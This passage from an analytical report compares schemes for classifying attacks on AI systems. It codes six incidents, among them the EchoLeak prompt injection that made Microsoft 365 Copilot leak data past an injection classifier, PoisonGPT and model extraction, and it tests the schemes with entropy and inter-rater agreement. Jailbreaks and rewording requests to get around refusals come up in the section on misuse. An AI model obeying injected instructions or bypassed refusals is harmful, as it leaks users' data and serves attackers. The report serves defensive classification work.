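A similar objection applies to technical ease. The attack on a retrieval store counts as easy because it scores 3 on four criteria, even though it needs administrator rights. Someone without those rights can't carry out this version of the attack, however little time and skill it takes.

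All these ratings are expert judgements. Hub France IA calls them generic and subjective, and asks readers to adapt them to their own organisation. It considers the time rating especially likely to go out of date, since attacks that once took a day to prepare may become quicker. It assumes that model extraction takes weeks or months of work and advanced skills, but the same sheet cites researchers who recovered part of two OpenAI models, Ada and Babbage, for less than $20. The two statements are compatible because the researchers' attack focused on the last layer, but the rating depends on how much of a model the attacker wants.

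The longer French edition, Hub France IA's *Analyse des attaques sur les systèmes de l'IA*, says that a deeper risk analysis could rank countermeasures by level of risk, but that the working group did not attempt this. To classify incidents, it adds traceability, rather than reliability, to the three classical criteria. This makes sense for responders, who need to know whether they can still reconstruct what the attacker did.

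### Axis, first level or separate table

*AVOIDIT* (Simmons, Ellis and colleagues, 2009) classifies general cyberattacks by attack vector, target, defence, operational impact and informational impact. With two separate axes for impact, an analyst can record what an attack did to operations separately from what it did to information.

Kjaerland's 2005 study of intrusions included impact as a category. Applegate and Stavrou, who developed a later taxonomy, valued the study because it examined how the targets of attacks were related to their impact. Analysts can make this comparison only if they label target and impact separately. *Classifying Cyber Events* used a taxonomy of effects to analyse more than 2,400 publicised events from 2014 to 2016 and found that industries differed in their mix of exploitive events, such as data theft, and disruptive ones.

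NIST's index instead places the violated property near the top of its tree, and *Securing AI Systems* puts impacts in a separate table. The disagreement is partly about what these schemes classify. An analyst can record an incident's effects on an axis because they have already happened, but an attack type has only possible effects. Prompt injection has nine in the 2026 edition, and an axis that allowed one answer would force the analyst to pick one in advance. A table therefore suits a catalogue of attack types, while an axis suits a collection of incident reports. Even for incidents, one axis may not be enough, for example when an intruder both copies files and disables the computer.

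The table shows which effects are possible but not how bad they are. The French scores combine all the effects of an attack into one number. Scoring each link between an attack and an effect separately would address both problems. Prompt injection could then have a low score for revealing a harmless system prompt and a high one for system compromise.

### What the context adds

Suppose a photo album app and a car use the same image classifier, and a sticker on a stop sign makes the classifier label it a speed limit sign. In both cases the entry component is data, the affected component is the algorithm, and the violated property is integrity. But the app's user only misses a picture when searching for "stop sign", while the car may drive into a junction without stopping and injure someone.

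The loss depends on what the output controls and on whether anyone can correct the mistake in time. The French evasion sheet gives a generic impact score of 3.00, which would be too high for the album. An analyst therefore can't complete the fourth step of the vector without knowing how the organisation uses the model, and the security team may have to ask the people who run that part of the business.

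Context can also make a low-ranked attack serious. Membership inference has the lowest impact score of the ten, but *Securing AI Systems* gives the example of a model trained on records of loan defaults. Learning that a person's record was in the training data reveals something about that person's finances. The same discovery would reveal almost nothing if the model were trained on public product reviews. A bank could reasonably raise the confidentiality rating from 2 to 3, which would raise the overall impact from medium to high because the other three criteria don't apply.

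### Misuse of a working model

The frameworks differ most visibly on attacks in which a user gets a model to do something its owner has forbidden. The Japan AI Safety Institute classifies safeguard bypass under integrity. Hub France IA rates a jailbreak as high for confidentiality and reliability but only medium for integrity. NIST lists misuse under its own heading.

Confidentiality, integrity and availability describe what a system's owner and legitimate users need from it. In a jailbreak, a user is the attacker, and the victim may be someone who has never used the system. Suppose a user tricks a chatbot into giving accurate instructions for building a bomb. The service remains available, and if the instructions are already public, confidentiality isn't breached either. Hub France IA quotes an international standard that defines integrity as "accuracy and completeness", which an accurate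 answer doesn't violate. The answer would violate integrity under the broader definition by Papernot and colleagues, which covers any output of the attacker's choosing. The French reliability criterion fits better than either definition, since its highest level includes illegal content and results that divert the system from its purpose.

Some misuse doesn't fit that criterion either. A fraudster may ask a translation model to translate a letter that asks a pensioner for their bank details. The model translates the letter correctly, as intended, and the fraudster bypasses no restriction. The impact vector then has an entry component (data) and a loss (the pensioner's savings), but no affected component and no violated property. Leaving those two steps blank is more accurate than forcing labels on them, and it shows that the fraudster used the model as a tool and did not attack it, so there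 is no component to repair. The provider can still close the fraudster's account or train the model to refuse such letters. If the fraudster then rewords the request to get around the refusal, the algorithm becomes the affected component and the case counts as an attack, although the pensioner receives the same letter.

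## Do several axes tell more than one? Tests on incidents and on users

Researchers can test whether several axes are worth the extra work by labeling the same attacks with both a simple scheme and the three axes, then comparing what a defender learns from each about the damage and the right response.

### Six cases, coded twice

Two of the six cases date from 2025. One of them, EchoLeak, was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions from a company's e-mails and documents. Reddy and Gujral describe in *EchoLeak* how a single crafted e-mail could make Copilot send confidential data to an outsider without any action by the victim. The attack had to get past several protections, including a classifier meant to catch prompt injection. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, the researchers who found the flaw told Microsoft in January 2025, and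 Microsoft finished the patch in May. The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* reports no evidence that anyone exploited it maliciously.

ShadowRay 2.0 was a real criminal campaign against Ray, an open-source framework that spreads AI computations over a cluster of machines. In *ShadowRay 2.0*, Lumelsky and Elbaz (2025) report that attackers used a known flaw to take over Ray clusters and make them spread the attack to others. Aviatrix, a security vendor, adds that the attackers used the clusters' graphics processors to mine cryptocurrency and hit clusters both in clouds and in companies' own data centres.

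The other four cases are older: the malicious torchtriton package, the chatbot Tay, the altered language model PoisonGPT, and the hosted credit-risk model that researchers copied with 1,150 queries. Researchers demonstrated EchoLeak, PoisonGPT and the copying of the credit-risk model, so the six cases are not representative of what criminals usually do.

| Case | Stage | Property | Target | Mechanism | Location |
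|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Use | Confidentiality | Data → data | Instructions hidden in content | Cloud service |
| ShadowRay 2.0 | Neither | Availability | Platform → platform | Ordinary software attack | Cloud service and own servers |
| torchtriton | Neither | Confidentiality | Platform → platform | Ordinary software attack | Own servers |
| Tay | Training | Integrity | Data → algorithm | Changing what is learned | Cloud service |
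| PoisonGPT | Training | Integrity | Algorithm → algorithm | Changing what is learned | Own servers |
| Credit-risk model | Use | Confidentiality | Data → algorithm | Reading information out | Cloud service |

Some of these labels are debatable. ShadowRay 2.0 and torchtriton fit neither training time nor use time, because they didn't change what a model learned or send inputs to a trained one. ShadowRay 2.0 counts as an attack on availability because mining takes computing power away from the owner, but Aviatrix also mentions possible data exposure. ShadowRay 2.0 also needs two location labels, although each incident is supposed to get only one. torchtriton ran on the machines of people who installed it, some of which were probably laptops, so "own servers" is only the closest fit. The label for PoisonGPT assumes that a company downloads the model and runs it itself.

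### Which distinctions change the response

The simple scheme gives EchoLeak and the copying of the credit-risk model the same labels, "use" and "confidentiality". A limit on queries would hinder the copying but not EchoLeak, which needed only one e-mail. The mechanism axis separates the two. It also separates the attack on Tay from the copying of the credit-risk model, although both have the target label "data → algorithm". Tay's owner had to repair or withdraw the model, while the credit-risk model still worked as before.

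Tay and PoisonGPT share a mechanism but differ in location. Microsoft could take Tay offline for everyone at once, whereas each company that had installed PoisonGPT would have to find and replace its own copy. The two cases from 2025 differ in a similar way. The Hacker News reports that Copilot's customers didn't have to do anything about EchoLeak, because Microsoft fixed the service centrally. The flaw in Ray was two years old when the campaign came to light, and many clusters were still vulnerable, each with its own operator.

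*On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* describes an axis that sorts ordinary software flaws by whether they are in a configuration, an implementation, a protocol (an agreed way for devices to communicate) or an algorithm. If every product that follows a protocol inherits a flaw, giving the flaw one identifier makes it clear that the protocol's designers have to fix it. The location label is similarly worth recording when it shows who has to install a repair.

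For other entries in the table, the extra labels add little. An analyst who knows that ShadowRay 2.0 was an ordinary software attack learns almost nothing more from "platform → platform". Its two location labels don't matter much either, because the operator has to keep outsiders away from the cluster in both places.

The three axes also leave out the point of attack (host machine or supply chain), which matters when choosing a defence. ShadowRay 2.0 and torchtriton have the same target and mechanism but need different defences. CERT.at's *Tageszusammenfassung* (2025), a daily bulletin from Austria's computer emergency team, notes that ShadowRay 2.0 hijacked exposed clusters, so a company could have protected itself by keeping its cluster off the public internet. That would not have stopped torchtriton, which developers downloaded from a public software index. The two attacks' location labels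 differ only because ShadowRay 2.0 also hit clouds, which does not affect the choice of defence.

In *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, Willison calls EchoLeak an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products. He warns about systems that combine access to private data, exposure to malicious text and a way to send data out. This is the most useful observation about EchoLeak, and none of the axes covers it. The owner of another assistant can check for the combination, and removing any one of the three should prevent this kind of theft.

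### Measuring how much a label clarifies

"Clarify" can have a measurable meaning: a label clarifies an attack to the extent that it reduces uncertainty about the attack's impact. Information theory measures uncertainty by entropy. If an impact Y takes the value y with probability p(y), its entropy in bits is

H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y), summed over all impacts y

The entropy is 0 if the impact is certain and 2 bits if four impacts are equally likely, because finding the right one then takes two yes-or-no questions.

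Conditional entropy is the uncertainty that remains, on average, once the label X is known:

H(Y | X) = Σ p(x) H(Y | X = x), summed over all classes x

The impacts of the six cases fall into four groups. EchoLeak and torchtriton expose private information, and Tay and PoisonGPT produce bad answers. The credit-risk case leads to a copied model, and ShadowRay 2.0 leads to stolen computing power. The groups therefore have probabilities of 2/6, 2/6, 1/6 and 1/6, which gives an entropy of 1.92 bits.

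Knowing the mechanism settles the impact in four of the six cases. The exception is "ordinary software attack", which covers one theft of computing power and one leak. These are equally likely, so 1 bit of uncertainty remains in that class. Since the class holds two of the six cases, the conditional entropy is 2/6 × 1 = 0.33 bits. The same calculation for the other labels gives:

| Label | Classes in use | Uncertainty left, in bits |
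|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1.92 |
| Location | 3 | 1.13 |
| Stage | 3 | 0.67 |
| Target | 4 | 0.67 |
| Property | 3 | 0.46 |
| Mechanism | 4 | 0.33 |
| Stage and property | 4 | 0.33 |
| Target and mechanism | 5 | 0.33 |
| Target, mechanism and location | 6 | 0 |

The simple scheme of stage and property does exactly as well here as the mechanism axis. But part of its success is circular, because the property already describes the damage. A responder who knows that confidentiality has been lost has already observed part of the impact. Stage alone leaves twice as much uncertainty as mechanism does.

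The result also depends on how the analyst groups impacts. If a copied model counted as a leak of private information, knowing the property alone would leave no uncertainty about the impact.

Adding the target to the mechanism doesn't reduce the uncertainty, because it only separates Tay from PoisonGPT, and both had the same kind of impact. The separation still helps with choosing a response, since Tay's owner could screen the conversations Tay learned from, while a company that might download PoisonGPT needs to check where the model came from. An analyst who cares more about responses than losses could repeat the calculation with Y as the repair that worked.

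### Why finer schemes need new attacks

The zero in the last row means little, because the three axes together put each case in its own class. The class therefore determines the impact, just as the case's name would.

Splitting classes can never raise the conditional entropy on the cases used to calculate it. For any second label Z,

H(Y | X, Z) ≤ H(Y | X)

This holds because a class with mixed impacts is at least as uncertain as its parts are on average. Even a meaningless label can therefore seem to help. The "cloud service" class contains EchoLeak, Tay and the credit-risk model, which have three different impacts, so its entropy is log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits. Suppose an analyst tosses a coin for each case and gets heads for EchoLeak and tails for the other two. Splitting the class by coin result puts EchoLeak in a class with 0 bits of entropy and the other two in a class with 1 bit. The average,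 weighted by number of cases, falls to 2/3 × 1 = 0.67 bits.

A fair test must use attacks that played no part in designing the scheme or estimating its probabilities. The analyst uses old cases to estimate the probability of each impact in each class, then tests those estimates on new cases. The penalty for each new case is −log₂ q bits, where q is the estimated probability, within the case's class, of the impact that occurred, so a confident wrong prediction receives a large penalty. To avoid probabilities of zero, the analyst can add one imaginary case of each impact to every class.

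Suppose a second campaign attacks Ray clusters in the same places but steals private files instead of computing power. The table compares the penalties for this attack with those for a campaign that mines cryptocurrency again.

| Label used for the prediction | Penalty if files are stolen | Penalty if mining is repeated |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.74 bits | 2.32 bits |
| Mechanism | 1.58 bits | 1.58 bits |
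| Target, mechanism and location | 2.32 bits | 1.32 bits |

Only one attack in the data has these labels on all three axes, the ShadowRay 2.0 mining campaign. The three-axis scheme therefore predicts another mining campaign well, but it predicts file theft worse than a scheme with no labels. The mechanism axis groups ShadowRay 2.0 with torchtriton, so it makes a reasonable prediction in either case.

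The finer scheme might do better with more old cases, but it would need many of them. Three entry components, three affected components, five mechanisms (including ordinary software attacks) and five locations give 3 × 3 × 5 × 5 = 225 combinations. Even with 225 incidents, an average of one per combination, most combinations would be empty in practice.

### When two people label the same attack

Entropy calculations assume that the labels are correct. If two people agree on each axis 90% of the time, independently of the other axes, they agree on all axes 73% of the time when there are three (0.9³) and 59% when there are five (0.9⁵). To agree on all five 90% of the time, they would need to agree on each one about 98% of the time.

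Disagreements on different axes may not be independent, because a vague incident report probably causes disagreement on several axes at once. If all disagreements concerned the same cases, the two people would agree on every axis 90% of the time, however many axes there were. If no two disagreements concerned the same case, they would agree on every axis 70% of the time with three axes and 50% of the time with five. Disagreement also matters less to someone who searches a database by a single axis, because the other labels don't affect the search.

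Agreement can also be high by chance when most cases belong to one class. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. Suppose two people sort cases into two classes and agree on 90% of them. If each uses both classes equally often, then p_e = 0.5 and κ = 0.8. If each puts 90% of cases in the same class, then p_e = 0.82 and κ is 0.44.

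In *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025), engineers sorted failures of AI services into four causes. A second round of labelling on 31 of the failures agreed with the first about 90% of the time (κ = 0.89), close to the figure in the calculation. These failures were accidents rather than attacks, and the engineers had first refined their rules on a pilot set.

In *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* (2026), two researchers sorted 100 security advisories by the 2025 edition of the OWASP Top 10. Their agreement on the labels was 0.76 by kappa and 0.95 by Gwet's AC1, which is less sensitive to classes of unequal size. Most OWASP categories don't apply to most advisories, which may explain the gap. Agreement figures are therefore hard to compare unless they use the same measure.

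Software can label many more incidents than people can, but agreement between programs is weaker evidence than agreement between people. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) had three language models each sort the 6,639 incidents behind OWASP's current ranking into 20 categories or mark them as out of scope. It treats the models' agreement as a sign of confidence. But models trained on similar text can make the same mistake, and the researchers could check precision by hand only for the 6,297 security incidents, not for the 342 reports of other harms.

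### Agreement in vulnerability scoring

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates the severity of software flaws from 0 to 10. In version 3.1, the rater answers eight questions, and a formula turns the answers into a score. The questions work much like axes, so studies of CVSS indicate how people might handle a taxonomy with several axes.

Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2023), in *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, asked 196 CVSS users to rate four flaws each. They chose questions that experts had called difficult. The last column of the table gives the probability that two randomly chosen users agree. If users split 60 to 40, for example, that probability is 0.6² + 0.4² = 52%.

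| Question | Flaw | Approximate split | Two users agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack vector: from where can the attacker exploit the flaw? | Google Chrome | 70% network, 30% local | 58% |
| Attack vector | Adobe Acrobat | 60% local, 40% network | 52% |
| User interaction: does somebody else have to do something? | Malicious code in a link | 76% yes, 24% no | 64% |
| User interaction | Malicious code stored on a web page | 58% yes, 42% no | 51% |
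| Scope: does the damage extend beyond the vulnerable component? | Five different flaws | 60% no, 40% yes | 52% |

In the taxonomy used here, attack vector is similar to the point of attack, and scope is close to asking whether the affected component differs from the entry component. Users disagreed about the Acrobat flaw's attack vector because the harmful file may arrive over a network, while the faulty program runs on the victim's computer. One participant said that asking ten people about scope was like tossing ten coins, and the results were close to that. The target axis could lead to similar disagreement, because an analyst has to decide where one component ends and the next begins.

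Wunder and colleagues found no relationship between years of using CVSS and correct answers, but people who consulted the official documents while rating did better. About 30% of participants had never read the documents. Clear definitions may therefore improve agreement if people look them up. When 59 participants rated two of the flaws again nine months later, 68% of them arrived at a different severity than before for at least one.

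Most participants still considered CVSS useful. One wrote, "While I like CVSS for the questions it asks, I dislike the scoring". Questions can help people think through a flaw even if their answers differ.

Combining many answers into a few classes can hide such differences. For *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), a security analysis of a system that lets AI agents make payments, eight people answered 21 questions about each threat they rated. A formula then used the answers to sort the threats into severity bands. Pairs of raters agreed on the band 92% of the time, but they may have agreed less often on the 21 answers, because different answers can lead to the same band.

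Coarse labels also separate fewer cases. *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge* (2026) compared CVSS and other numerical scores with SSVC, which sorts vulnerabilities into a few classes according to what the defender should do. SSVC distinguished considerably less between vulnerabilities than the numerical scores did. This is a drawback only if the extra distinctions would lead to different decisions. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) found that CVSS and SSVC agreed no more than expected by chance, with kappas between −0.01 and 0. Both schemes could still be reliable, since a severe flaw may not need urgent action if nobody can reach it.

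### Agreement in AI incident databases

*Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to testing a multi-axis scheme for attacks on AI. Its reporting form covers the model, its supply chain, the attack, the target, the life-cycle stage, the attacker's intent and the harm, among other things. Three of the researchers used the form to tag five incidents. They measured agreement with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of tags two people share by the number of different tags the two used between them. The index ranged from 0.65 to 0.78, with a mean of 0.71. If two people assign ten tags each, 0.71 means that they share about eight.

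The three researchers disagreed most about harm, a subject in which two of them had much less background. They also disagreed about whether an incident could affect other systems. Agreement with ChatGPT was lower, at around 0.55, so Bieringer and colleagues recommend using language models only to help human taggers. Early feedback was that the form was bureaucratic, because it asked for information that reporters didn't have or didn't want to share outside their company. Bieringer and colleagues reply that some users may need only a subset of the questions. The form has still become the basis for a standard from the European standards body ETSI.

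*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) tested human raters on a simpler task, deciding whether incidents matched a given topic, and they agreed less than one might expect. The average kappa between raters was 0.56 for injuries involving autonomous vehicles and 0.68 for chatbots. A language model agreed with the raters slightly better than they agreed with one another, but each topic had only three or four raters, too few for a reliable comparison.

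Incident reports sometimes lack the information needed to classify an incident. *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents* (2022) describes a trial in which expert annotators used the Goals, Methods, and Failures (GMF) taxonomy to classify the technical causes of 41 AI incidents. They could mark only 49% of the labels as known and marked the rest as potential. They also listed an average of 3.8 technical causes per incident, which would be hard to record in a scheme that allows one answer per axis.

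Pispa and Halunen, in *A Comprehensive Artificial Intelligence Vulnerability Taxonomy*, found similar gaps. They propose three questions about a vulnerability: which stage of the system's life cycle it affects, which qualities (such as accuracy or safety) it undermines, and how far an attacker could control the system. They tried the questions on two published attacks, because public databases lacked some of the information needed to classify vulnerabilities in real products. Even so, they rated the impact of a tampered chip as level 1 or 2 and that of altered road signs as level 3 or 4, depending on the circumstances. The levels are also ambiguous, since "level 3" means in one passage that the system is unavailable and in another that it takes wrong actions.

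Few incidents get detailed labels. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI, offers GMF and a taxonomy of harms from the research centre CSET. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) reports that 214 incidents had CSET labels and 188 had GMF labels. By March 2026, the database contained 1,366 incidents, and Krawczyk and colleagues report that most entries had only basic details, such as a title and a date. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) confirms that nobody has applied any of the taxonomies to the whole database. A scheme with many axes can't support statistics about attacks if most of its fields are empty.

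### What is known about users

Siva Kumar and colleagues tested Microsoft's 2019 list of failure modes with its intended users, including teams across the company, 23 external partners, standards organisations and governments, and revised it in response. Software developers and lawyers often interpreted machine learning failures as familiar attacks, such as data theft, so the researchers put more emphasis on the differences from ordinary software. They don't say how often the misunderstandings occurred or whether the revision reduced them.

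Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, surveyed 12 professionals and had 15 students try two security puzzles, one of which involved poisoning a bakery's chatbot. Professionals with a security background were more likely to worry about attacks on machine learning, but those with a machine learning background were not. A survey of 12 people is only weak evidence, but if the finding holds more widely, the engineers who build a model may need a taxonomy that doesn't assume knowledge of security terms.

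Kakkad and colleagues sorted the vulnerabilities that participants mentioned into privacy, information security, embedded systems and reverse engineering, and feature extraction. This list mixes a property, a field, a type of device, a method and a part of the system. This suggests that people don't naturally describe attacks one axis at a time, although the researchers, not the participants, chose the categories.

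Their summary of the Berkeley taxonomy defines an integrity attack as one that aims for false positives, whereas the Berkeley researchers wrote of false negatives. The two definitions are consistent if "positive" means "accepted" in one and "harmful" in the other, but a reader who compared them would have to work this out. Even a scheme with only three axes and short definitions can change when other people restate it.

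None of these studies compares how users of a simple scheme and users of a multi-axis scheme classify the same attacks. Microsoft's work improved one list, and the 2026 study examined attitudes and teaching. The case for several axes therefore rests on worked examples and on evidence from related schemes. Researchers could test it directly by randomly assigning incident responders to one scheme or the other, giving both groups the same reports, and measuring how long they take, how often they agree and whether they choose a suitable first response.

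### A simple label first

Responders often have to act before they have enough evidence for a detailed classification. In *A double-edged bleeding edge*, the security company Sophos proposes starting with a simple taxonomy and using a detailed one later. Defenders first decide whether the attacker used AI or targeted it, then choose a subcategory. This is meant to give them a "fast, unambiguous label" when an incident comes in. Later, they can use the more detailed MITRE ATLAS to break the attack into steps, find countermeasures and share the results.

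The proposal fits much of the evidence on agreement. People can record a coarse label quickly, without guessing at details that the first report leaves out. The proposal also avoids statistics like Sophos's example of a 300% rise in "AI-related incidents", which would mean little if it combined phishing e-mails written by a chatbot with attacks on coding assistants.

But the first label influences the response. Sophos says its two main categories "call for different defensive postures", with better detection for attacks that use AI, and policies and secure design for attacks that target it. If the first label is wrong, responders may spend the first hours looking in the wrong place. Sophos doesn't report testing how often this happens or how quickly people correct a wrong label.

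The subcategories are also more ambiguous than Sophos hopes. "LLM poisoning", which includes malicious text in a model's retrieval system, counts as an attack on AI. Poisoning a workflow built on a language model so that it delivers malicious content to users counts as a use of AI. Planting text in a company's document store to make its chatbot recommend a fraudulent website fits both descriptions.

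EchoLeak is hard to place as well, because there is no separate subcategory for prompt injection. "LLM poisoning" is probably the nearest, but its advice is to be careful with links and commands that a model provides. This wouldn't have helped, since EchoLeak didn't require the victim to click anything.

A first label does less harm if it records only what responders have observed, such as where the system runs and what has gone wrong, and marks everything else as unknown. GMF's distinction between known and potential labels lets responders write down a suspicion without presenting it as a finding. For EchoLeak, the first entry could have been "cloud service, confidential data sent out, mechanism unknown, possibly a stolen password". Once someone had found the e-mail, responders could have changed the mechanism to "prompt injection, known".
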